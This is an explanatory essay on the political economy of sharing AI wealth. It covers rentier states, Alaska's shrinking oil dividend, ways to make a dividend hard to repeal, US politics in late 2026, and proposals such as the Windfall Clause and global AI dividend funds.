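Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that AI could undo this settlement. Factory owners needed healthy, educated workers, and even feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food. Owners of robots would need neither, so Carvalho thinks they would have no incentive to support a basic income. They might also become hard to tax. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and the things it buys. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax.

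Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. The family example also leaves out taxes that don't depend on a sale, such as those on land or robots. But a government has to be willing to collect these taxes, and one that relied on a few AI companies for its revenue would have to bargain with them over how much they paid and what the money was for.

### What oil states show

Some governments already depend on income that takes few workers to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states. Many have neglected their people, which is part of the "resource curse".

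| Country | Government when oil money arrived | What happened to the population |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Democracy | The state saved much of the money and spends part of the return on public services |
| Oman | Autocracy | Deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births between 1971 and 2010 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Autocracy | Deaths of young children fell from 263 to 109 per 1,000 births over the same period |

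Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income from 1995 to 2014, slightly over $8,000 a person per year. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that Oman shared more of this income because its ruler feared revolt. The sultan took power in 1970 during an armed rebellion and spent heavily on public services. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which rulers share when they feel threatened.

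Norway shared its oil wealth without any such threat, but it had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) suggests that this order matters. Most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for the US and Europe, which would enter an AI boom as democracies.

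However, Norway gets only about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. The Norwegian government still depends on its taxpayers, but a government might not after full automation. The resource curse is also in dispute. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic.

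Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it doesn't run out and could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. Oil states provide no evidence of what happens when soldiers and officials can be replaced, because even the harshest of these states has needed people to guard its rulers.

### Why sharing might last

In a democracy, people who lose their jobs keep their votes, and they would greatly outnumber the owners of AI companies. In 1981 the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard showed how this could lead to more redistribution. Suppose the government taxes all income at a rate t and pays out the revenue equally, and higher taxes discourage some production, so that:

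payment = (t − t²) × average income

A voter whose pre-tax income is r times the average then does best with a tax rate of (1 − r) / 2. If the voter with the median income decides the election, the tax rate depends on how far that voter's income has fallen below the average.

| Middle voter's income, compared with the average | Tax rate this voter prefers | Payment, compared with average income |
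|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 17 percent | 14 percent |
| One third | 33 percent | 22 percent |
| One twentieth | 47.5 percent | 25 percent |

Real elections follow this model only loosely. Income inequality in the US has risen a lot since 1980, yet Congress has cut the top rate of income tax from 70 to 37 percent. Voters care about many other things, and some hope to become rich. But few have so far had to live without any pay, and having to do so might change what they vote for.

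Sharing would also become cheap. Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost about a sixth of today's GDP, but less than 0.1 percent of GDP if the economy were 200 times as large. Owners who felt even slight sympathy for everyone else, or slight fear of them, might gladly pay that much.

Owners also compete with each other, so some might want allies among the public. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that part of Britain's elite supported wider voting rights because it wanted politicians to spend on public works, such as sanitation, instead of favours for their supporters. If they are right, people can gain power without threatening anyone.

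### Persuasion, policing and rivalry

Votes protect a dividend only while elections are fair and voters can make up their own minds. Carvalho expects AI wealth to fund lobbying, political donations and media influence, and AI entertainment to distract people from politics. AI could also make protest harder. Martin Beraja and colleagues, whose work Carvalho cites, found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the purchases helped suppress later protests.

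Drago and Laine add that rulers who share out of fear can go back to repression once the danger has passed. They expect AI surveillance to detect nearly all serious threats to a government, and cheap armed drones to defeat most uprisings. Human forces are less dependable than drones, which would disobey an order to fire only if someone had designed them to. In 1986 Philippine marines refused to fire on crowds in Manila, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country within days.

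The Chinese evidence comes from a state that was already authoritarian, so it shows that surveillance can keep such a government in power, but not that it can make a democracy authoritarian. In a democracy, much would depend on who could command automated police and whether courts and legislators could stop them.

Rivalry between countries weakens the argument that sharing would be cheap. Another essay in *The Intelligence Curse* points out that greed and competition have no natural stopping point, and tensions between countries have risen even though the world is richer than ever. In the earlier example of fast-reproducing robots, a country that invests half of its output grows by 45 percent a year. If it pays out another 5 percent of output and people spend the money, growth falls to 40 percent. After ten years, a rival that started at the same size but didn't pay the dividend would be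 42 percent larger.

A payment that cost only 0.1 percent of output would leave the country less than 1 percent behind. Competition therefore threatens a dividend that takes a large, fixed share of output much more than it threatens a guaranteed minimum income. People might keep enough to live on while their share of the economy shrank.

### Alaska's dividend since 2016

Alaska cut its dividend even though its people hadn't lost their votes or their jobs. State law still contains a formula that ties the payment to the fund's investment earnings. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for the dividend, and residents received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula didn't oblige the state to pay, because the legislature must approve the money each year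 and the governor can veto it.

Politicians have negotiated the amount ever since. According to Fortune (2025), lawmakers widely consider the old formula unaffordable. It would have paid about $3,900 in 2025, but residents got $1,000, the lowest amount after inflation since payments began in 1982 (Juneau Empire, *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference committee*).

Voters objected, with limited success. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent had opposed spending any of the fund's earnings on government services. In 2018 Walker gave up his campaign for re-election, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full dividend and return the money people had missed. The legislature refused to do most of this. A governor can't force it to, because he can reduce or remove a budget item but not increase it (Alaska Public Media, 2025). A high dividend needs the agreement of both chambers and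 the governor, so any one of them can block it.

The same thing happened in 2026. Paying the full formula dividend would have cost about $2.47 billion, Juneau Independent reports. That is nearly as much as the state's education and health departments combined, according to figures in Chilkat Valley News. The budget reached the House floor with a dividend of about $3,800, which depended on taking almost $1.5 billion from savings. Three minority Republicans then helped the majority remove that dividend, and the House passed one of $1,500 instead, according to KMXT (2026). The final budget the House approved provided $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote* reports.

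Elections seem to have some effect on the size of Alaska's dividend. *Politicized?*, an article on the conservative news site Must Read Alaska, criticizes the dividend for now being higher in election years. Payments averaged about $2,500 in 2022 and 2024, but only about $1,140 in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The sample is small, and the $1,200 payment for 2026, also an election year, barely fits the pattern.

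Alaska's constitution forbids spending the fund's principal, but an ordinary law was not enough to protect the dividend, which has shrunk while the fund has kept growing. Alaskans had good reasons to disagree about the dividend, since a larger one meant either less money for schools or new taxes in a state without an income tax. A national dividend could shrink in the same way, even if the rich did not conspire to cut it.

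### Ways to bind a later government

No law can make a promise completely safe, but some arrangements are harder to undo than others.

| Method | What protects the payment | How a later government could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | Congress has to vote to change it | Change it, or leave the money out of the budget |
| Constitutional right | Large majorities have to agree to a change | Interpret the right narrowly |
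| Shares in people's own names | Property law | Tax or seize the shares |
| Independent trustees | Politicians don't control the money directly | Appoint loyal trustees |
| Early enactment | Recipients vote to keep it | Let it fall behind prices or output |
| Trigger agreed in advance | Payments start automatically | Postpone the trigger or redefine the statistic |

A constitutional right to the dividend would be the hardest to repeal. Amending the US constitution takes two thirds of both chambers of Congress and three quarters of the states, so 13 states could block a repeal. The right would be just as hard to pass, and a mistake in it would be hard to correct. A fixed sum would soon become trivial in a boom, while a fixed share of GDP could become unaffordable if the revenue funding it fell. A fixed share of a particular source of revenue, such as permit fees, would avoid both problems,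 but people would have to accept that the payment might fall.

Individually held shares make small cuts harder, but in 2008 Argentina nationalised private pension accounts worth more than $20 billion. Trustees are safer if several governments must agree to change their instructions. Major changes to Canada's national pension plan, for example, need the consent of at least two thirds of the provinces, together containing at least two thirds of the population.

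If a government enacts a dividend early, the payment has time to win defenders while workers still have all of their leverage. Nobody yet knows who will end up rich, so people can also support a dividend as insurance. US Social Security, enacted in 1935, is the best example of a payment that won defenders. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted workers to pay into it so that they would feel entitled to their pensions and no politician could abolish the program. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right to the benefits, yet Congress has mostly left the benefits alone.

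Alaska's legislature must vote each year to pay the state's dividend, while Social Security payments continue unless Congress votes to change them. That rule and the separate payroll tax that funds Social Security probably explain much of why its payments have been more secure. A dividend with its own revenue and automatic payments would therefore be safer than one that competed for money every year.

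Buterin's idea of agreeing in advance on triggers for an AI slowdown could also work for a dividend. A law could raise taxes on capital and start payments if, say, the share of adults with jobs fell below 45 percent. People who expect AI to create new jobs could accept the law because they think it will never take effect, and people who expect mass unemployment could accept it because they think it will.

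Agreements that take effect automatically have a mixed record. A US programme automatically extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. But a 1997 law was supposed to cut Medicare payments to doctors whenever spending grew too fast, and Congress postponed the cuts 17 times and then repealed the rule. Triggers seem to work better when they pay people than when they take money from a well-organised group. A dividend trigger would do both, so its supporters might want companies to start paying into a fund before anyone needs the money.

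Drago and Laine would rather preserve people's leverage than rely on promises. They want technology that keeps people economically useful and prevents any company or government from monopolising AI. Carvalho recommends stronger competition policy and choosing some legislators by lot, so that at least those legislators wouldn't need to raise campaign money. These measures could make a dividend last longer, but keeping people useful may be impossible if machines come to do everything better and more cheaply.

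### Politics at the end of 2026

Sharing AI wealth is popular. In a poll of 1,690 US adults by the survey firm Verasight, published in July, 69 percent supported transferring half the stock of the largest AI companies to a public fund. Support was 64 percent when the question linked the plan to Bernie Sanders (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). This support might still shrink once opponents start to campaign. Californians rejected a wealth tax in November, which suggests that voters may not approve taxes on the rich.

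More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now" in July. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that they asked leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI to benefit society. They did not recommend a specific policy, such as a dividend or another way of sharing income.

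Politicians who usually oppose each other also support some form of sharing, but they disagree about who should control the money. In *AIPolitics 20*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders observes that both Donald Trump and Sanders want the public to own part of the AI companies. The left would use a public fund to pay for services such as health care and child care, while the right prefers to give people shares or cash directly, partly to keep the money away from government programmes. Saunders expects this dispute to outlast the one over whether to share at all.

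Some AI leaders want to share for reasons like those Acemoglu and Robinson describe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned other billionaires that if they don't support a good tax on AI, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Saunders thinks a concession that people win, like the New Deal, lasts longer than a gift, because the giver can take a gift back. But he acknowledges that Otto von Bismarck created Germany's social insurance from above in the 1880s to weaken the socialists, and it survived. Bismarck's government could make employers pay, whereas today's AI companies are helping to design the scheme that would bind them.

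Trump has used the word "dividend" for two other plans. In September he promised $5,000 to every American adult if Republicans kept control of Congress. Fortune's *Trump tries to bribe Americans to vote Republican with promise of $5,000* (2026) put the cost at more than $1 trillion. He said growth would pay for it, according to ABC News' *Trump defends proposed $5,000 dividend as 'reward'* (2026). Republicans then lost both chambers. The result is a reason to doubt that people simply vote for whoever offers them money, though voters may not have believed the promise or may have cared more about other things.

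His other plan is for data-centre companies to pay the places where they build. In September he suggested bonuses for teachers and dividends for residents, IANS's *Trump pitches dividends from AI data centres* (2026) reports. On 21 October he urged companies to "MAKE DEALS" with towns, according to The News International's *Trump calls for data center dividend for local communities* (2026). He did not say how much they should pay, who would qualify or when. EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 60 percent of adults said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area.

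These payments would depend on leverage. A town can demand money because it can refuse or delay a building permit. Once the data centre is running, the town has much less to bargain with, so it would need a long contract. People who live far from any data centre have no permit to withhold and would receive nothing.

Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats in November, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). From January they can hold hearings on a new version of Sanders's bill and bring it to a vote. They may not agree on it, since their new members range from democratic socialists to moderates who won in states that Trump carried. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Congress can pass taxes and spending with a simple majority through a special budget procedure, but rules about board seats and shareholder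 votes might not qualify.

Trump could then veto the bill. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives to join them. A federal dividend therefore almost certainly needs Trump's signature until January 2029. Trump and Sanders might agree on a public stake in AI companies, but they would still have to settle who votes the shares and whether the income goes to public services or directly to individuals.

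## What people outside the leading AI countries would receive

A dividend for every American would exclude 96 percent of the world's people. AI could take their jobs too, but most of the chips, AI companies and profits would be in the US, China and a few other countries. People abroad also can't vote in American elections, so a US politician who cut their payments would face little political risk.

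### Why national dividends leave most people out

A government can pay a dividend only from income it can tax or assets it owns. Suppose an American bank pays 1,000 people in Manila $6,000 a year each to answer its customers' calls, then buys the same service from an AI company for $1 million a year. The workers lose $6 million in pay, and the Philippine government loses the tax on it. The bank's $5 million saving and the AI company's revenue both arise in the US, where the Philippine government can't tax them. The Philippines earns close to $40 billion a year from outsourced office work like this.

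Poor countries could also lose factories. Companies moved production there because workers cost less, and Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, expects some to bring it home if machines become cheaper than even the lowest-paid workers. The blog 12 Grams of Carbon asks how other countries could then trade their way out of poverty, since countries get rich by joining global supply chains. Yelizarova cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, of which only $1.7 trillion, or 11 percent, would reach developing countries outside China.

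According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), poor countries would do better if robots stayed clumsy, because these countries have many young workers and could specialise in goods that take physical work to make.

### Plan A's payments abroad

Benzinga reports that in Plan A, the US government also pays adults in the rest of the world. About 4 billion people receive an average of $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035. The payments exclude China because it has its own AI boom.

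| | 2032 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment per adult abroad | $1,200 | $10,000 |
| US dividend per adult | $45,000 | $1 million |
| Ratio | 1 to 38 | 1 to 100 |
| Total paid abroad | $4.8 trillion | $40 trillion |
| Total paid to Americans | $12 trillion | $270 trillion |
| Total abroad as a share of US GDP | 5 to 9 percent | 7 to 12 percent |

People abroad would receive 28 percent of the combined payments in 2032 but only 13 percent in 2035. The payments abroad also make the 2035 figures less plausible, because if the boom starts slowly, total payments would reach 93 percent of US GDP and leave almost nothing for investment.

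For a poor family, $1,200 per adult is a lot of money. Output in low- and middle-income countries outside China averages about $4,200 a person, and in the poorest countries it is well under $1,000. But the payment would replace only a fifth of the lost salary in Manila.

A commenter on the forum post *Job-Less Utopia* says the scenario's appendix gives plausibility as its only reason for paying foreigners less. By the commenter's account, the lower payment reflects a guess about what a US government might agree to, not a claim that Americans deserve more.

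Even the smaller payment would far exceed past foreign aid as a share of output. The Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, cost just over 1 percent of US output a year. American foreign aid was about a quarter of 1 percent in 2023. Plan A's payments would take at least 20 times that share.

The US might have a selfish reason to pay, because any country outside the agreement could host robot factories without a cap. A government would have less reason to host uncapped factories if it stood to lose $1,200 per adult. But this kind of bargaining would favour countries that can build robot factories, and the poorest countries can't.

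### How growth might spread without payments

Poor countries might not need payments if AI soon made their economies grow too. Coefficient Giving lists four reasons to expect a delay. Rich countries do more office work, which AI can automate first. Poor countries have less money for machines and pay higher interest. They often lack reliable electricity, data and experienced managers. Their low wages also make automation less worthwhile.

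Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. If that cost halved every three years, it would take about 14 years to fall to $2,000. The wait would be shorter if the robot did the work of several people, and longer if power cuts often stopped it.

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, turns this into a formula for how many years a poor country's automation lags behind the frontier:

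lag = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The cost disadvantage is how many times more machines cost, relative to labour, in the poor country than in the rich one. If the disadvantage is tenfold and that relative cost halves every three years, the lag is about ten years. Faster technical progress shortens the lag.

A ten-year lag behind the frontier matters little when growth is slow. At 2 percent a year, it leaves a country about 18 percent poorer than it would otherwise be. In Latham-Proença's main case, AI raises growth at the frontier from 2 to 18 percent a year over 15 years, and a country ten years behind ends up with a fifth of the income it would have had without the lag. For other cases, the table shows how much higher the country's income would be without the lag, once the gap stops widening.

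| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over | Growth at the frontier | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 7.7 percent | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 75 percent | 12.1 percent | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 7.5 times |
| 100 percent | 18 percent | 2.2 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Nobody gets poorer in this model. In the main case, average income in the lagging countries rises from $4,200 to about $22,000 in 25 years, compared with about $108,000 if they had adopted AI immediately. Nothing in the model closes their gap with the leading countries afterwards, although it would close if the boom faded in the leading countries first.

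The ten-year lag is partly Latham-Proença's judgement, based on a study of 25 technologies in 139 countries by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. The internet reached slow countries about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones reached them about eight years after. Latham-Proença adds a few years because countries outside the West use new technologies less than half as intensively as Western ones. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, similarly find that poorer countries' chances of catching up depend less on access to AI than on their capacity.

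High profits could speed up adoption during a boom, unless manufacturers sold their limited supply of machines to high-wage countries first. A cap like Plan A's would make them more likely to do so. Plan A gives 35 percent of the global allowance of new chips and robots to the US, which has about 4 percent of the world's people, so the payments abroad could be seen partly as compensation for the cap.

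The model leaves out trade, cross-border investment and who owns the machines. Benzell and Ye (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, include cross-border investment, and their results are worse for poor countries. Their simulation divides the world into 17 regions and makes labour's share of US income fall ten times as fast as it otherwise would.

By 2050, US GDP is over 70 percent higher than without the faster automation, but world GDP is almost unchanged. Companies in rich countries want to buy far more machines, while people there save less because they expect to be richer later. This raises interest rates, and investors move their money out of regions that still use older technology. If the US would otherwise have produced a fifth of world output in 2050, the rest of the world would have to produce about 18 percent less on average to offset the US gain.

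In Benzell and Ye's simulation, China doesn't adopt the new technology until 2046, because its labour is cheap. That already looks wrong, since Chinese factories now install more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Cheap labour may therefore delay automation less than they assume. Competition for investment would still be a problem, especially for countries that have to borrow abroad to build power stations.

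Coefficient Giving values each year cut from the lag at $42.6 trillion in today's money, almost nine times Plan A's payments abroad in 2032. Shortening the lag through better electricity grids and schools might therefore do more for poor countries than cash. But no one has shown what it would cost to shorten the lag by a year, whereas cash raises incomes immediately.

### Three proposals for sharing worldwide

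| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What would make them pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies with enormous profits | Humanity in general | A contract signed in advance |
| Global dividend | AI companies, firms that automate, and governments | Everyone, starting with the poorest | Ownership of shares; loss of access to AI; fear of economic collapse |
| Global AI commons fund | AI companies, chipmakers, data centres and firms that cut staff | Citizens of a state, a country or the whole world | Tax laws in each country |

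**The Windfall Clause** comes from a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Under the clause, an AI company would promise, while its future is still uncertain, to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The promise costs little to make because the company will probably never have to pay. The report left the exact terms open.

Yelizarova mentions a threshold of 1 percent of world output, now about $1.1 trillion a year. That is roughly seven times the oil company Saudi Aramco's 2022 profit, one of the largest in history. The threshold would rise with world output, and competition could keep every company's profit below it. If 50 equally profitable companies together earned 40 percent of world output, each would earn 0.8 percent and owe nothing.

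A company could also move profits to a subsidiary or keep reinvesting them. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and Valenti writes in *The Intelligence Dividend* that the idea has mostly not been put into practice. Valenti would start with a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on electricity for large AI data centres. Electricity use is easy to measure, but the fee would raise little. If the data centres used 500 million megawatt-hours a year, a $3 fee would raise $1.5 billion, or less than 40 cents for each of the 4 billion adults in Plan A's programme.

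**The global dividend** is a proposal from the Windfall Trust, where Yelizarova is a founding researcher. A fund would pay a small income to the poorest communities first, then raise the amount and include more people as money came in. The fund could own shares in AI companies, receive part of the taxes that governments collect from them, or charge large firms that replace many workers. AI developers would require those firms to pay the charge before using their best models.

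Shares are the most enforceable of these options because they give the fund a legal claim, but someone has to buy or donate them early. The charge on firms would work only if all leading developers imposed it. Otherwise, a firm could switch to a developer that didn't impose it, or run a model with freely downloadable weights on its own chips. Yelizarova acknowledges that this arrangement would be fragile, and expects governments to cooperate mainly in a crisis, as 44 countries did at Bretton Woods in 1944 when they designed a new monetary system.

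Yelizarova also wants people to have a legal right to the payments. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, for example, pays each member $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects the payments. After communism, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to brokers. Yelizarova thinks Czechoslovakia did better because it explained its vouchers to the public. Even there, investment fund managers stripped many companies of their assets, so small shareholders need legal protection as well as information.

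Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* proposes a **global AI commons fund** financed by a levy of 10 to 15 percent on AI companies' revenue above $1 billion, taxes on chips and data centres, a fee for training data, and public shareholdings. Part of the money would go to retraining and public services.

Equal Right, which campaigns for a basic income, expects the levy to raise tens of billions of dollars a year at first. If it raised $50 billion a year, an equal payment to everyone in the world would be about $6 a year. Companies that make losses would also pay the levy, since it taxes revenue.

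No world government exists to collect these taxes. The US could collect most of them but would have little reason to send the money abroad, though it might if it got something in return. Equal Right cites the Marshall Islands as the first country to legislate a national basic income paid from a wealth fund. The US largely financed that fund, under an agreement that also gives it military rights in the islands.

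A government could also buy shares in AI companies itself, because, as Trammell and Ho point out, shareholders receive dividends wherever a company operates. A country with an income of $4,200 a person could invest 2 percent of it, or $84 a person, every year. At a 15 percent return, it would have about $1,700 a person after ten years and could pay out $85 a year, so poor countries can give their people some protection this way but not enough to live on.

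### Who has a claim to the money

The four main moral claims would divide Plan A's $17 trillion for 2032 very differently.

| Claim | Who would receive the $17 trillion |
|---|---|
| Citizens come first | Americans, about $63,000 per adult |
| Pay for training data | People in proportion to what they wrote or made |
| Equal shares for all | Every adult outside China, about $4,000 each |
| Do the most good | The poorest people first |

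The case for putting citizens first is that Americans pay for the courts, roads and research that AI companies use, and live under the laws that would create the dividend. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that people owe economic equality only to those who live under the same state, because the state imposes its rules on them in their own name. But he also thought that everyone has a duty to relieve extreme poverty anywhere. His view could therefore justify a much larger dividend for Americans, but not ignoring everyone else.

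**Training data and shared knowledge.** The campaign *The AI Pledge for Humanity* bases its call for an AI dividend on the words, images and discoveries that AI learned from. People in every country contributed to these, so the argument also applies to people outside the leading AI countries. Yelizarova suggests a trade in which AI companies get exemptions from copyright law and everyone else gets an income.

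Paying people for the training data they contributed would mostly favour rich countries. English accounts for over 40 percent of Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers train on, while more than 700 million adults cannot read. These adults would receive a share only if knowledge were treated as a common inheritance, regardless of who wrote it down. That argument supports equal shares and does not depend on who supplied training data.

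**Equal shares.** Paine thought that the earth belonged to the whole human race, but his fund would have paid only the people of one country. Capita argues that if machines create wealth by improving themselves in ways nobody fully controls, that wealth can't rightly belong to any one person or company. By the same reasoning, it can't rightly belong to any one country. The argument gets stronger as AI does more of its own development, but people still built and paid for the first machines.

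Latham-Proença assumes that a 1 percent rise in income does the same good for anyone. On that assumption, a dollar does the most good when it goes to the poorest people. For example, $10 for someone who lives on $1,000 a year does as much good as $860 for someone with $86,000.

About 800 million people live in extreme poverty. *Why UBI won't save us from AI and what might* cites economists' estimates that lifting them all out of it would cost less than $300 billion. Even if the US had to pay this every year, the annual cost would be about 6 percent of Plan A's payments abroad in 2032.

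The case for sending money abroad would still apply after extreme poverty ended. If the US moved 1 percent of its 2035 dividend abroad, each American's $1 million payment would fall by $10,000, and the payment to each adult abroad would rise by $675, or nearly 7 percent. Applied strictly, the same argument would justify more transfers until everyone had the same income, but American voters would almost certainly refuse long before that.

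### Getting the money to people

About 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and about 1.3 billion adults have no bank or mobile-money account. Larger payments also make fraud more tempting. If 1 percent of Plan A's 4 billion recipients were fake, false claims would cost $400 billion a year by 2035. The identity project World, which Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to check that each person registers only once. Kenya suspended the scans in 2023 over privacy concerns.

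Some governments would take the money. During Syria's civil war, the government made UN agencies exchange aid dollars at an artificial rate. Natasha Hall, Karam Shaar and Munqeth Othman Agha found that the government kept about half of each dollar exchanged in 2020. Payments straight to people's phones are harder to intercept, but a government can still tax them, or cut spending on schools and clinics by the same amount. A government could also block the programme, and the US could do little about that without punishing the people it meant to help.

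Very large payments could damage the economies that receive them. In Malawi, where about half the population are adults, $1,200 per adult would roughly equal the country's entire current output. The inflow would raise the value of the currency, making Malawi's tobacco and tea more expensive abroad. Some exporters would close, and people would have little to fall back on if the payments stopped.

The US has cut off foreign aid suddenly before. The Trump administration cancelled more than 80 percent of the programmes of USAID, the US aid agency, within two months of taking office in 2025.
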